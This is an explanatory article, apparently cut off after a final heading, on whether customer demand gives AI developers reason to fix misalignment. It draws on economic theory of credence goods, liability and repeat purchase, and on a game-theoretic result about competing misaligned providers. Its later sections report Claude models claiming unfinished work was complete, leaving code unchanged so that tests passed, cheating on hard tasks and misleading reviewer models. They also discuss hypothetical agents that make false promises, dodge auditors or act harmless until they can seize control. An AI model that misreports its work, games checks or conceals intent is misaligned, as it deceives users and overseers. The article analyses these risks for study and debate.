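# Customer demand for reliable AI as an incentive to fix misalignment

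## The claim that customers will make developers fix misaligned AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need paying customers, and many people in and around the industry expect this need to drive some of the work of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. A business buys an AI system to do a job, and a system that pursues something else does that job badly. A developer that wants to keep the customer will therefore find out what went wrong and fix it. If this is right, pursuing revenue will lead developers to do much of the safety work that people otherwise expect to come from regulation or conscience.

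The idea matters most for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. An agent may make a mistaken payment, which is harder to ignore than a wrong sentence from a chatbot.

### A shop that wants a refund agent

The manager of a hypothetical online shoe shop is thinking of giving an AI agent the refund requests that her clerks now handle by hand. The agent would read each shopper's message, look up the order, apply the shop's policy, and then pay or refuse. An agent that pays people twice, or refuses people who are owed money, could easily cost more than the clerks, and she would cancel it within a month or two. The developer knows this, so it has a strong incentive to fix such errors before trying to sell her the agent.

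Those errors are a matter of *reliability*, which is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does its task. An AI system is *misaligned* when it acts against the intent of its developer or user, for whatever internal reason. A system can have either problem without the other. Suppose the agent occasionally loses its connection to the payment system and sends the same refund again. That agent is unreliable, but it isn't pursuing the wrong goal. Now suppose the developer trained the agent on a score that counted closed cases, and the agent closes difficult ones by telling shoppers that their money is on its way when it isn't. If it does this every time the same circumstances arise, it is very dependable, but it is working towards a goal that nobody at the shop or the developer wanted.

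Whether the manager can see a problem matters as much as what the problem is. The double payments appear in the bank statement within days. They are a *visible failure*, one that the customer (here, the shop that bought the agent) notices in ordinary use and traces to the AI product. The false promises could go on for months, because the dashboard shows cases closing faster than before and a shopper who is short forty dollars may simply give up. They are a *hidden failure*, one that the customer does not notice or cannot trace to the product. A hidden failure can become visible, for instance when an accountant samples closed cases and calls the shoppers.

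An *outsider* is someone harmed by an AI system that they neither bought nor sold; economists say "third party". Strictly speaking, the shoppers are outsiders, since the shop chose the agent, but they can buy their next pair of shoes elsewhere, so the shop bears some of the loss. Other outsiders don't have this option. If thieves discover that the agent will refund purchases made with stolen cards into a new bank account, the cardholders, who may never have heard of the shop, can't respond by shopping elsewhere.

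A real trial came fairly close to this example. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing firm, to see whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 could run the vending machines at Anthropic's headquarters. The model failed to raise prices on items in demand, told employees to pay into an account that did not exist, and offered a 25% discount to all Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. The claim about customers is most persuasive in a case like this, where anyone with access to the ledger could see that the shop was going badly and no business would have paid for such a shopkeeper. But these look like failures of competence, so the trial is little evidence of whether a buyer would catch an agent that ran the shop well while working towards a different goal.

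### Demand alone, or demand with help

The claim that customers will make developers fix misaligned AI has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, demand is enough to make developers fix the misalignment that matters, as long as firms are free to sell and buyers are free to choose. In the weak version, demand helps, but something else, usually law, has to deal with the problems that demand doesn't lead developers to fix. On a close reading, nearly everyone cited for the claim holds some form of the weak version.

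The exception is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computing hardware company and co-founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In a late 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he argued that the market selects for more reliable, safer and more aligned AI systems far more efficiently than heavy regulation, which he expects the biggest firms to write in their own favour. He compared the process to the domestication of wolves into dogs, since people keep running the models that are useful to them and this shapes the models over time. When Fridman raised a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers that governments and companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, Verdon called the figure arbitrary. He said firms would spend whatever they needed to reach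 the reliability customers demanded, and independent auditors would emerge because buyers would want proof.

Even this version depends on liability law, because Verdon's argument starts from the premise that whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does. If the shoe shop must compensate everyone its agent cheats, it will demand an honest agent, and the shoppers' losses will affect the developer through the shop's buying decision. Without liability, the shop has much less reason to demand one. Verdon also said that companies and consumers will not put capital into things that have negative utility "to them", which leaves open what happens when the negative utility falls on someone else.

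In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," the sentence people quote most readily for this claim. It concludes their prediction that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI, mainly because of market forces. They add that regulation can and should strengthen both the ability and the need of organisations to keep people in control. They also expect market forces to give developers and deployers an adequate incentive to prevent accidents in many cases, and they think safety regulation should fill the gaps. They support this outlook by arguing that misbehaving systems fail in low-stakes uses before anyone trusts them with high-stakes ones, and by comparing self-driving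 car firms.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "controlled" to mean subject to auditing, monitoring, narrow access rights, fail-safes and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. They are sceptical of alignment as a defence and want the main protections to sit outside the model. For the shoe shop, their advice would be something like capping each refund and having a clerk check a sample of the payments. A shop with those controls might be content to keep using an agent whose underlying goal is wrong. So their sentence supports the idea that customers will pay for control of AI systems, but it gives less support to the idea that developers will fix the misalignment itself.

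They also name three ways in which their optimism might fail. Competitors may race, because the advantages of deploying AI are so large that the usual penalties no longer deter carelessness. A company may be so big that it could do enormous damage before it eventually went bankrupt; their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. Or a relatively obscure deployer may lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself. They propose regulating sector by sector to address races, and preventing concentrations of power to address oversized firms. They treat the escaped agent as a case of catastrophic misalignment, which they consider the most speculative risk they discuss and against which they again want defences outside the model.

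Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, has inside knowledge of the AI industry and a commercial interest in it. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, recorded in January 2026, she said that business customers had chosen Claude because of its guardrails, and that competitors then found they had to offer guardrails too. She calls this a "race to the top". In her other example, rivals set up teams for interpretability (research into what happens inside a model) after job applicants told them that such a team would make them keener to join. This is weaker evidence for the power of customers, because the pressure came from recruits. Speaking of AI's risks and its uneven spread around the world, she also said that corporations could not solve the problem even together, and that governments and civil society would have to act.

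A few months later she narrowed the claim further. In an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June, she said that safety and sales had been in complete agreement "until pretty recently", because businesses are risk-averse and do not want unpredictable models. She said the new tension is about time. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic had held back a new class of model from general release because of what attackers might do with it. Customers told the company that they wanted access, so in that instance demand conflicted with caution. She also described some areas of regulation as absolutely critical.

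Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, limits the claim in another way. He told Kahn that "Businesses value trust and reliability", but that firms which serve consumers tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. In the same article Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, says the customer's test is whether the model did what they asked, yes or no. This sounds like a test of alignment, but a buyer can apply it only to requests whose results she checks. The manager of the shoe shop, for example, would have answered yes for months.

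Leopold Aschenbrenner is often grouped with the writers who make this claim, but his argument is of a different kind. In 2023, before he worked on alignment at OpenAI, he predicted that the inability to align very capable systems could become the main constraint on deploying them. Customers play a small part in his argument. He expected the pressure to come from journalists, employees, company boards, regulators and the national security establishment, and to arrive abruptly, as the covid lockdowns did. He also made the commercial argument that no firm could use a model across the economy without being able to ensure that it kept within the law. But he meant the prediction as a warning. He thought developers were not on course to solve the problem, because their methods depend on people judging a model's output, which people can't do once the output is beyond their understanding. He also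 acknowledged that the public response might be useless.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that market forces and regulation will shape the values of future AI systems more than developers' personal convictions will, because companies that ignore their customers generally lose to companies that don't. He assumes that someone has already solved the technical problems of alignment, so his view is weak evidence that customer demand will solve them. He also concedes that AI development may stay concentrated in a few firms, which would make it harder for a competitor to displace one of them.

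### Six links

In all these versions, the same six steps lead from a fault in an AI system to its repair. Customer demand alone can bring about the repair only if every step occurs.

1. The failure shows itself. Something observable goes wrong while the product is in use, and early enough to matter.
2. The buyer notices it and traces it to the product. The shop's manager has to see that refunds are going astray and blame the agent, when she might blame her own policy, her staff or the bank.
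3. The buyer can leave. Another supplier exists that does not have the same fault, and the switching cost, meaning what she must spend to move, is bearable.
4. The loss exceeds the cost of repair. The developer stands to lose more from departing customers than it would spend on the fix, counting any delay and any loss of performance that the fix brings (researchers call this the alignment tax).
5. The repair removes the cause. The developer changes whatever made the agent deceive shoppers, and does more than suppress the instances that led to complaints.
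6. The harm falls on people who buy. If it falls on outsiders it is what economists call an externality, a cost that does not enter the price, and the developer's sales figures carry no trace of it.

Each link in the chain depends on the one before it, so moderate weaknesses in several links add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault becomes apparent at half of the shops that use an agent, that half of those shops' managers trace it to the agent, and that half of those managers could realistically change supplier. Then only one shop in eight puts any of the developer's revenue at risk. Someone can therefore agree that businesses dislike bad products and still doubt that this puts much pressure on the developer.

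Hardly any critic disputes that customers dislike misaligned AI. Those who worry about catastrophic risk question whether failures will be visible and whether fixes will correct the underlying problem. They argue that a system might behave well in every situation that buyers meet and badly in a rare one that they don't, and that a developer who works only on the problems that block sales may come to believe that its systems are safe because they look safe. Others question whether customers can notice failures and trace them to a product. Fridman objected to Verdon that information in a market is not always perfect and that people acting in bad faith manipulate the system. Verdon replied that free speech and the free flow of information are the remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that consumers find it hard to assess a product's safety, and that attributing harm to a product is fairly simple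 after a transport accident but extremely hard with social media.

Critics less often directly attack the assumptions that buyers can leave and that fixing misalignment is worth the cost to the developer. Most of the doubt about these comes from supporters' own caveats. Barnett worries that a handful of firms could dominate the market, which could leave dissatisfied buyers without an alternative. Verdon shares this worry, which is one reason he wants open models to stay close behind the leading ones. Races between developers, and customers who press for a model before its developer thinks it safe, give the developer more to lose by taking time over a repair.

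The two camps disagree less about harm to outsiders than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that earlier industries raced to the bottom on safety because firms could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and that the races ended once regulation made the firms bear those costs. Their escaped agent is the extreme case, since the deployer's customers might notice nothing before it harmed people who had never dealt with the company.

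## Economic theory of when buyers' demand makes a seller fix a defect

Since about 1970, economists have studied most of the steps by which buyers' demand could make a seller fix a defect, using examples such as used cars, car repairs and hamburgers. Their models explain when a seller who could profit from poor quality will supply good quality anyway. Most of these economic models assume that the seller knows the quality of its product. An AI developer may not, so they describe a somewhat easier problem than misalignment.

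### What buyers can judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer learns their quality. Buyers can inspect a *search good* before they pay, while they discover the quality of an *experience good* by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Darby and Karni (1973), added the *credence good*, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using it.

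An AI agent has qualities of all these kinds. The shoe shop manager can compare prices before she signs up, and she finds out about double payments by using the agent. Its honesty with shoppers who never complain is a credence quality, because she could use the agent for a year without finding out whether it is honest with them.

The usual examples of credence goods are services from experts. A car owner can tell that her car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment. The mechanic can therefore sell her a repair she didn't need, or bill her for one he didn't do. An AI agent that reports work it never did is much like a mechanic who bills for a repair he didn't do. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than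 a physician or a member of a physician's family. Perhaps surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who can check their advice, though doctors' families may simply be warier of surgery.

Markets for credence goods can still work. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts choose prices that give them no reason to cheat if three conditions hold: customers are alike, it is much cheaper to have one expert do both the diagnosis and the repair, and customers can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for doing too little. Every earlier model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer reviewed also assumed verification or liability in some form, so this literature gives little reason to expect the market to work when a buyer has neither. Car owners can get some verification by asking the mechanic to leave the old part in the trunk. To get similar verification, the shop would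 need a log of the agent's messages and payments, and somebody to read it.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) concerns a different problem, that buyers can't always tell good products from bad ones before they pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 to buyers and half are worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $7,000. An owner who won't sell a good car for less than $8,000 keeps it, and once buyers realise that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $4,000. Subwiki's *Adverse selection in experience goods* attributes the failed trade to uncertainty alone, since a buyer who could see the quality would offer more than the seller's minimum. A developer that spends more to build an honest agent has the same problem as the owner of the good car, unless it can prove to buyers that its agent is more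 honest.

### Repeat business and the temptation to cheat

A seller who depends on repeat customers has a reason not to cheat them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that reason is strong enough to prevent cheating. They left the courts out of their model, so the only penalty for poor quality is lost business. They made that penalty as severe as they could by assuming that when a firm cheats one customer, all the others find out and never buy the high-quality product from it again.

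Even so, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. At that price an honest firm makes no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. A firm that secretly supplies the cheap version makes a profit for one period. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the quality they can check in advance, so nobody supplies the better product.

The way out is a higher price. Suppose a firm earns a profit of Q in every period by being honest, and the interest rate per period is r. Its future profits are then worth Q/r today. If it cheats, it earns a larger profit G once, worth G/(1 + r) today. It stays honest as long as

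G/Q < (1 + r)/r.

At an interest rate of 5% a year, cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than 21 times the yearly honest profit. The threshold is this high only if the firm cares about the distant future. A start-up that discounts future profit at 50% a year, because it may not survive or a rival may overtake it, will cheat for anything over three times its yearly honest profit.

Leaving a known fault in an AI product is cheating in this sense, since the developer saves the cost of the repair and charges as though it had made it. Several of Klein and Leffler's further points then bear on AI:

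- If buyers forget, don't talk to each other, or keep arriving without knowing the firm's history, the firm has more to gain from cheating, and the price has to be higher to keep it honest.
- If everyone knows when the firm will stop selling, no price is high enough. It will cheat in the last period, so buyers won't pay for quality then, which makes the period before it the last one that matters, and so on back to the start.
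- Frequent purchases help, because the firm has less time to profit before its customers find out. So does a wide range of products, if customers who feel cheated by one of them stop buying the others too.
- The mechanism is unlikely to work where a cheating firm can expand its output at little extra cost. Their extreme example is money, which costs almost nothing to print. Software is also cheap to copy, although running a large AI model costs something for every request.

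Competition gives a developer a reason to fix defects only if the price stays above cost. Customers need rivals to switch to, but if those rivals drive the price down to cost, the developer loses nothing when customers leave. In Klein and Leffler's model, the price stays above cost because firms compete by spending on things like advertising and shopfronts, which lose their value if customers leave. Spending on training an AI model might have the same effect, if nobody else would pay much for the model once its customers had left.

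The product in this model is an experience good, so buyers always discover that the firm has cheated them. They also have to know which firm to blame. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't identify who made a poor product, the whole industry loses future sales and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. A shop manager who gives up on all AI agents after a bad year punishes the honest developers along with the one that cheated her. MacLeod surveys later work on contracts and finds that how efficient repeat purchase is depends heavily on the kind of good, and that in many situations performance pay and better law would increase total output.

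### A rule for when a developer repairs a fault

Lost sales and legal liability can be put into one rough rule. A developer repairs a fault when

R·n·s + p·k·min(H, A) > C,

where C is the cost of the repair. In the first term, R is the developer's yearly profit, n is the share of customers who notice the fault, and s is the share of those who leave because of it. In the second, p is the yearly chance that the fault harms outsiders, H is the size of that harm, k is the share of it that the law charges to the developer, and A is the developer's assets. The expression min(H, A) means whichever of H and A is smaller.

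The rule covers a single year and assumes that the developer knows all these numbers and that the repair works. Society would use a different test for the harm to outsiders. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. By that test, a repair that removes the danger completely is justified if C is less than p·H, regardless of k and A.

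Suppose the developer of the refund agent makes $1 billion a year and discovers three faults. All the numbers here are invented.

Every customer notices when the agent pays a refund twice, and 10% would leave. The developer stands to lose $1 billion × 1 × 0.10 = $100 million, and the repair costs $40 million, so it fixes the defect.

Only one customer in 20 notices that the agent is promising shoppers money that never arrives, and 10% of those would leave. The developer would lose $1 billion × 0.05 × 0.10 = $5 million. This repair also costs $40 million, so the developer leaves the fault in, even if false promises harm each shop as much as double refunds do.

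*Payment attack.* Thousands of companies use the agent, and a flaw in it would let an attacker turn every copy against the payment system at once. The chance of this is 1 in 1,000 each year, and it would cost outsiders $1 trillion. Customers see nothing wrong beforehand, so the sales term is zero. Even if the law holds the developer liable for all of the harm (k = 1), the developer can lose only its $50 billion in assets. Its expected loss is therefore 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year, while the expected harm to society is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. The developer would skip a $200 million repair because it costs four times what the developer expects to save, even though the repair is worth five times its price to society.

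Each of these results would reverse if one number changed enough while the others stayed the same:

| Fault | Developer's decision | Any one of these changes would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Double refunds | Repair | Fewer than 4% of customers leave; the repair costs more than $100 million |
| False promises | No repair | More than 40% of customers notice; more than 80% of those who notice leave; the repair costs less than $5 million |
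| Payment attack | No repair | The developer's assets exceed $200 billion; the yearly chance exceeds 1 in 250; the repair costs less than $50 million |

Some of these changes are quite plausible. Customers might put up with double refunds if every rival's agent made them too, or if switching suppliers meant rebuilding the shop's software. Word of the false promises might also spread, and if the few customers who noticed told all the rest, as in Klein and Leffler's model, the developer would stand to lose $100 million and would fix the defect. It would also fix the defect if the 5% who noticed were its largest customers and it stood to lose $40 million of profit from them.

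These results also depend on counting only one year of losses. If the customers who leave over false promises never return, the developer loses $5 million every year, and the repair pays for itself after eight years (ignoring interest). The repair against the payment attack pays for itself after four. Counting one year makes sense if the developer will soon replace the model with one that needs the same work again. A repair that carried over to later models would be much easier to justify.

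Nobody can measure the yearly probability of the payment attack from experience. If it is below 1 in 5,000, the repair isn't worth $200 million even to society. A developer that would rather not spend the money has a motive to believe the probability is that low.

When k is less than 1, multiplying min(H, A) by k fits a legal system that sometimes holds the developer fully liable and sometimes lets it off. If the law instead always charged the developer a fixed fraction of the harm, the term would be p·min(kH, A), and even 5% would take all $50 billion.

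### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

The payment attack is a case of the judgment-proof problem, in which someone who causes harm can't pay for all of it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a person or firm that can make an accident less likely by taking more care. If care costs x, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes harm H, society does best by minimizing x + p(x)·H. But an injurer whose assets A are less than H can't lose more than A. If it cares only about its average result, it minimizes x + p(x)·A instead and takes too little care.

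Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant, which could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely. An AI developer could likewise release an agent it should have held back, and skip the repair. Once the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets, further harm makes no difference to its decision. If the payment attack would cost $10 trillion, the developer's expected loss would still be $50 million.

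A company whose assets exceed the harm it could do doesn't have this problem. The largest technology companies are worth well over $200 billion, and their owners would lose most of that in a disaster, so on these numbers one of them would make the repair. It could escape the pressure by moving the risky business into a subsidiary with few assets, if the courts let the parent company keep its own assets. Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that the law can also make a company judgment-proof by capping its liability.

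The developer's incentive also depends on the type of liability, which the calculation so far assumes is strict, meaning that the developer pays whenever its product causes the harm. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care, and Shavell shows that this gives it a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the developer had assets of $300 billion and the $200 million repair would only halve the chance of an attack. Under strict liability the repair would save it $150 million in expected damages, less than the repair costs. Under negligence, if a court accepted the repair as sufficient care, the developer would save the whole $300 million. But with assets of $50 billion it can save at most $50 million, so it skips the repair under either rule.

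Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because a developer in this position has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for full cover against the payment attack would be $1 billion a year, $950 million of which would cover harm the developer would otherwise never have to pay for. A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell finds that this leads to the right amount of care if the insurer can observe what the developer does and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, a fully insured developer has no reason to take any care, and the result is worse than having no insurance. Any insurer would also need a trillion dollars to pay the claim, or it would be judgment-proof itself.

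His other remedies also have drawbacks. A minimum level of assets would exclude small firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Safety regulation directly requires developers to take precautions, but only the ones the regulator knows to ask for. He also considers extending liability to others who control the injurer and have assets to lose, such as a parent company, and criminal penalties for people who wouldn't take care if only their money were at stake.

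*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses an exception, in which injurers with too few assets to pay full damages can spend too much on care. This can happen because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so that spending costs it nothing in that event. For a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance, this would lower the real cost of a $200 million repair by at most $200,000.

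### Alignment taxes and windfalls

The cost C in the repair rule includes the alignment tax as well as the engineers' pay. If the repair for double refunds also slowed the agent so much that the developer lost 7% of its profit, the total cost would be $110 million, and the developer would earn more by leaving the fault unrepaired.

Other work improves both the product and its alignment, which some people call an *alignment windfall*. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. It costs money, but it made models both more useful and less willing to help with crimes, so developers had a commercial reason to do it. The refund agent might offer a smaller windfall. If it cited the order and the relevant line of the shop's policy for every decision,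 clerks could check its work faster, which is worth paying for, and the manager would have a better chance of catching the false promises.

Under the repair rule, a windfall has a negative cost, so the developer does the work even if no customer would leave and no court would ever hear of the fault. The strong version of the claim about customers comes close to assuming that most important alignment work is like this. Some of it clearly is. Checking how a model behaves in situations unlike any in its training, or whether it has learned to behave well only until some rare trigger appears, is less clearly a windfall, because customers whose work consists of ordinary situations would notice no improvement.

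Whether something is a tax or a windfall also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted, and over what period. Work that loses money this year may make money over five years, and a law that makes developers pay for harm to outsiders can turn a tax into a saving. Developers can pursue only the windfalls they know about, and a company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret from competitors.

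### Competition among misaligned providers

All the models so far are about whether one seller will supply good quality. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead examines a market where every AI system is misaligned, but each in a different way, and whether a user who consults several of them can do as well as a user with a single aligned system.

They prove that she can, given an assumption about the market as a whole. The user has a *utility function* u(a, y), a score from 0 to 1 for how good the result is for her if she takes action a when the state of the world is y. Each provider i has its own function U_i(a, y), which scores the same results by what the provider wants. The assumption is that there are weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

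|Σ w_i·U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. In words, some weighted average of the providers' aims, shifted up or down by a constant, is never more than ε away from the user's own aims. Mathematicians would say that her utility function lies close to the *convex hull* of theirs.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems about treatments. Each system favours treatments that help the patient, but also favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. Suppose there are two companies with one drug each, and each system scores its sponsor's drug 0.2 too high. The average of the two systems scores both drugs 0.1 too high, so it ranks them correctly and is aligned with the doctor even though neither system is.

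The providers first commit to how their systems will converse. Knowing this, the user decides how to question the systems, then acts on what she learns. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no provider could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The theorem is that in every such equilibrium, the user's expected utility is at least what a perfectly aligned system would give her, minus 2ε. If the aligned system would give her 0.90 and ε is 0.03, she gets at least 0.84.

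The proof is short:

1. Imagine that one provider switches to the behaviour of a perfectly aligned system. The user could ignore all the others, so she would do at least as well as she would with the aligned system alone.
2. It doesn't matter which provider switches. Once the user knows her best action she will take it, whoever helped her find it.
3. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching. So the switch wouldn't raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities either.
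4. That average follows the user's own utility to within ε. If the switch doesn't raise the average, it can't raise her utility by more than 2ε, so she must already be doing almost as well as she would with the aligned system.

If the user were badly served, at least one provider would gain by being honest with her. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof. But the proof requires that an aligned system could lead her to her best action. Collina and colleagues relax this requirement in a second result, for a user who reports her beliefs truthfully and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best.

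A third result is closer to how a business buys software. The user tests every system, works out how well each would serve her on average, and then uses only the best one. The providers compete to be chosen, and she again does almost as well as with an aligned system. This result requires no assumption about how information is distributed, but the user must be able to measure how well each system serves her. The shoe shop's manager can't do that while the false promises stay hidden.

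Collina and colleagues tested the main assumption on three sets of data. In the first test, they prompted a language model to stand in for a person and had it judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then had a model rephrase the prompt in 100 ways to create imperfect copies of that person. The other two tests compared variations of a prompt with people's average film ratings, and language models' answers with people's answers in opinion polls. In each test, the best weighted combination came substantially closer to the target than any single model. In separate simulations of the game in which the user picks one system, she always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

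These experiments show that suitable combinations can exist. The rephrased prompts are a favourable case, though, because their errors are scattered around the right answer and tend to cancel out, while errors shared by all the providers would not. If both companies in the doctor's example preferred expensive drugs, the average of their systems would too, and adding a third company with the same preference wouldn't help. Different developers' AI systems probably share some faults, because the developers use similar training methods and sell to similar customers.

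The systems in the model also only talk to the user, who decides what to do. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that pays refunds by itself, which can do things nobody chose.

Customer demand also doesn't protect outsiders, because it guarantees only the user's welfare. When the user is a doctor, patients benefit because the doctor wants them to get well. A shop that is happy to see shoppers give up on refunds would be served just as well by an agent that wears them down, and a thief by an agent that helps with stolen cards.

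## The dispute over failures that customers do not see

The developer of the refund agent left the false promises in its product because only one customer in 20 noticed them. Critics think much misalignment goes unfixed for the same reason. Some also think customer pressure can make matters worse by turning failures that customers notice into ones they don't.

Their argument has four steps:

1. Customers judge outputs. The manager of the shoe shop sees closed cases, bank statements and the occasional angry email, but not what led the agent to act as it did.
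2. Developers train against what customers complain about. A complaint gives the developer an example of bad behaviour, and it adjusts the model until examples like that one stop.
3. Such training can remove the complaint without removing the cause. If the developer penalises the false promises that shoppers reported, the agent may learn to keep its promises. It may instead learn to break them only with shoppers who rarely complain.
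4. An agent that is good and an agent that looks good then sell equally well, until they meet a situation in which they behave differently.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The third is only a claim about what training can do, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does so. Most replies to the critics are about the fourth step, because those replying expect the difference between the two agents to become apparent while little is at stake.

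### Akash, Christiano and Critch

A commenter called Akash made an early version of this argument in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023). Akash agreed that developers would pay to avoid another embarrassment like Bing's chatbot, which had behaved erratically in long conversations. But commercial incentives push developers towards systems that appear to do what users want, and Akash doubted that developers would fund research on systems that deceive them. The methods developers do fund, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, might also stop working on more powerful systems.

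Another reader pointed out that Aschenbrenner wasn't relying on customers alone, and that the tests governments and the public demanded could be harder to fool than a consumer. So Akash's objection weakens the claim about customers more than it weakens Aschenbrenner's own argument.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had made a similar point in an earlier exchange with Andrew Critch. Critch argued that trillion-dollar technology companies would keep trying to make their systems do what the companies want, so a newcomer would do more good by studying how multiple AI systems and their owners affect one another. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, that a field is hard to expand quickly, and that AI might progress too fast for a last-minute solution. He added that for many uses people would be "reasonably happy with misaligned systems" that appeared to do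 a good job, kept the board happy and passed the best audits people could follow. Critch answered that the companies did need people like Christiano, and that his own advice was for the next researcher entering the field.

Christiano's version is more worrying because the systems he describes satisfy auditors as well as customers. An accountant who samples the refund agent's closed cases would catch the false promises described so far, but she would miss them if the agent had learned which cases accountants sample and made false promises only in the others.

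### Buyers who can't check and buyers who don't mind

In another forum debate, one participant thought that a developer that solved alignment and could prove it would have an advantage over its competitors. His opponent guessed that fewer than 500 people, and possibly nobody, could verify such a proof. The first participant replied that this is normal, since a few specialists check a safety argument and everyone else relies on their judgment or a regulator's. He added that customers would have a selfish reason to care, because an aligned system would serve them better. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires a body that buyers trust and that can follow the proof. Without one, the developer, like the owner of the good used car, cannot convince buyers that its product is better.

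A buyer may also know that a system is misaligned and use it anyway. In a further exchange, one writer argued that frightening systems make poor products. His example was AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself and whose workings are hard to inspect or steer. He said that companies want dependable services and that even a 1% chance of severe failure would deter them. They could also build agents from narrow parts, each with little information and access.

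His opponent replied that a capable misaligned system would act harmless, much as people planning a coup don't talk about it. Even an openly misaligned system could earn money if its owner controlled a button that delivered the one thing the system pursued, and pressed it whenever the system finished a job. This would work until the system was powerful enough to take the button. He also thought that reliability could be part of the problem, because plotters are less dangerous if they are too confused to carry out a plan. The man he was answering still has a point about most products on sale today, which couldn't carry out such a plan if they had one.

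### What Greenblatt saw

Much of the recent evidence in this dispute comes from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published in April 2026. It disputes the view, common especially among employees of AI companies, that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". That phrase comes from *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff and, as its title says, does not treat alignment as solved.

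Greenblatt mostly used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large or difficult tasks, they often stopped early and reported that they had finished. In their reports, they tended to list everything they had done, sometimes with check marks, and to play down or leave out what they hadn't. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran code that hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the old functions as a way to stay compatible with earlier code. When he asked whether it had really done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

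The models also did this with small jobs. One ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had failed with error messages. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the computers.

Outright cheating was common when a task was very hard and no program could grade the result cleanly. On some sets of tasks he saw it well over half the time. In one case, he had several agents work on the same problem and asked another to combine their methods. One method scored well only because it cheated. The agent that combined them didn't make this clear, so he wasted time refining the result. When he asked, it told him immediately.

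These failures are unusual in that a simple question often exposes them, but the user has to think of the question. Greenblatt tried stronger measures, including a mechanism that kept the agent working until it wrote that it had thoroughly completed the task, but the agent sometimes wrote this when it hadn't. Having a second model review the work helped more, but the first model's reports sometimes misled the reviewer, even about the exact kind of cheating he had told it to look for. Where the problems were worst, a combination of such measures resolved about 80% of one problem and about half of another.

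He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see much less of this. He often ran agents unsupervised for long periods, on tasks near the limit of their ability. His account is also one person's experience, and in many of his examples he can't say how much was misalignment and how much was lack of skill. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had a similar experience when he used Claude to write a research paper. He asked for a graph of the uncertainty in a calculation, and the model dropped one source of uncertainty because the range looked too large, then smoothed the curve. The graph looked great, and when Schwartz found out what the model had done, he realised he would have to check every step himself.

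### Why grading could produce this

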